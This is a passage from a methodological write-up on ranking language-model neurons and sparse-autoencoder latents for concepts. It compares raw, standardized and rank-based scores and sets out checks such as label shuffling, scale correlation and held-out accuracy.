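| RoBERTa | 1 | 0.590 | 0.392 |
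| RoBERTa | 6 | 0.589 | 0.451 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.580 | 0.328 |
| XLM-R | 1 | 0.534 | 0.368 |
| XLM-R | 6 | 0.590 | 0.408 |
| XLM-R | 12 | 0.497 | 0.253 |

Dividing by the range may have made the ranking worse, or it may have removed a bias that the other methods share. The only published results for MeanSelect are agreement scores, which can't distinguish these explanations. For some of the other methods, Fan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the selected neurons. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 95% for the L2 probe's ranking, 93% for the L1 probe's, 92% for Probeless, 91% for IoU and 81% for random neurons. The method with the best agreement did not give the highest accuracy, although a linear classifier may favour rankings from linear probes.

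### Recent work and sparse-autoencoder latents

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that ranks the same neurons by raw, standardized and rank-based scores and then tests all three lists. The nearest is a test by Oikarinen and colleagues on neurons with known concepts. It is only indirect evidence because it pools many neurons and concepts. Pearson correlation, a standardized score, came first with an average place of 1.6 among 17 entries, followed by the cosine similarity between activations and labels at 2.3. AUROC, a rank-based score, had a higher average result than the raw mean difference but a worse average place (10.9 against 8.8).

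Like gated MLP neurons, the latents of a sparse autoencoder can change scale without changing the output, because smaller output weights can offset larger input weights. Fixing the length of each latent's output weight vector at 1 removes this ambiguity in scale, but the latents can still differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts in language models, turns each latent into a yes-or-no variable using thresholds at different quantiles. It then calculates the variable's Matthews correlation with the label, which is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The result depends only on the order of the activations, so a spike counts the same as any other value above the threshold. In the earlier example of a good detector, four spikes of 1,000 lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.71 to 0.016. With a threshold at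 the median, the Matthews correlation would be about 0.68 with or without the spikes.

*ESSI* (2026), which searches for concepts in image models, rescales each latent to a maximum of 1 before training an L2-regularized probe. It uses the probe to select the smallest number of latents, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them. The rescaling prevents the penalty from favouring latents with large activations, but it depends on each latent's single largest value. If a latent normally reaches 10 but has one value of 1,000, its normal peak becomes 0.01, and the penalty then strongly disfavours it.

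The same search turned up no published comparison of either approach with the raw mean difference, so it isn't clear how much either improves the selection.

### Checks for a new ranking

A researcher can test a ranking with the activations used to produce it, as long as they come from a representative sample of tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the average result for correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66 when half of the inputs strongly activated the neuron.

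Shuffling the labels shows what the ranking looks like when no neuron responds to the concept. In a raw ranking, mostly the same high-variance neurons reach the top after every shuffle. If many of them are also in the top 20 for the real labels, scale is a likely reason. With standardized scores, the top 20 should change almost completely from one shuffle to the next, since two random lists of 20 from 768 neurons share about 0.5 neurons on average.

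Researchers should compare each neuron with its own shuffled scores. Using the highest shuffled score of any neuron as the cutoff is common but works badly for raw scores. With 100 tokens per class, a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 40 would put the 5% cutoff at about 11, far above an ordinary neuron's true difference of 1. For concepts that apply to words, a stricter check gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, as Antverg and Belinkov did to test their probes. A neuron that scores highly on these labels may be responding to a few common words.

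The correlation between the scores and the neurons' standard deviations measures the effect of scale on the whole ranking. It is best to use the standard deviation within the classes, because the overall one also reflects how well a neuron separates them. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $\log w$ across neurons, where $w$ is a neuron's within-class standard deviation. If the standardized differences follow one bell curve around zero regardless of $w$, the correlation between $\log|D|$ and $\log w$ is

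$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/8}} .$$

This correlation is 0.53 if the neurons' spreads typically differ from the average by a factor of 2, 0.70 for a factor of 3, and 0.90 for a factor of 10. A high correlation doesn't prove that the top neurons are wrong, because high-variance neurons may carry real information. But if the correlation is as high with the real labels as with shuffled ones, most of the ranking's order probably comes from scale.

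The researcher can also rank the neurons for two unrelated concepts, such as the past tense and the names of athletes, and count how many of the top $k$ they share. By chance, two lists drawn from $N$ neurons would share $k^2/N$ on average. If the raw lists share many more than this and the standardized lists don't, the excess probably comes from scale. If the standardized lists also share many more, the two concepts may have a common correlate, such as position or word frequency. The concepts need separate negative examples, because if they share them, a neuron's unusually high average activation on those examples lowers both of its mean differences. With equal class sizes, sharing negatives is enough to give the sampling errors of the two scores a correlation of 0.5.

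A researcher can check for massive activations by leaving out the first token of each input and scoring the neurons again. Scores based on text averages also need this check if the averages include the first position. If a neuron falls from the top 10 to below the top 100, its original score came mainly from the first token.

Held-out accuracy gives the most direct comparison of raw, standardized and rank-based scores. For each concept, the researcher takes the top neuron from each ranking, chooses a threshold on the training texts, and measures the neuron's accuracy on other texts. Scale gives a neuron no advantage, because multiplying its activations and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction. The candidates should include every neuron in the layer, with no filter based on mean difference. Counting the concepts on which each score does best is also useful,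 because an average can hide large gains and losses that cancel out.

The researcher should choose the layer on training or validation data as well. Suppose the researcher takes one useless neuron from each of 32 layers and scores them on a test set of 400 independent examples in balanced classes. Each neuron's accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the 32 will score about 55% by chance.

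A neuron that tracks position or word frequency can pass this test, because the held-out texts usually have the same imbalance between the classes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* handles a similar problem in physics by matching positive and negative events on five other variables, including the number of light pulses and their total charge. It then recalculates each latent's AUROC and keeps only the latents that still pass the threshold. For a language model, researchers can match the held-out tokens on position and word frequency, then measure each neuron's accuracy again.
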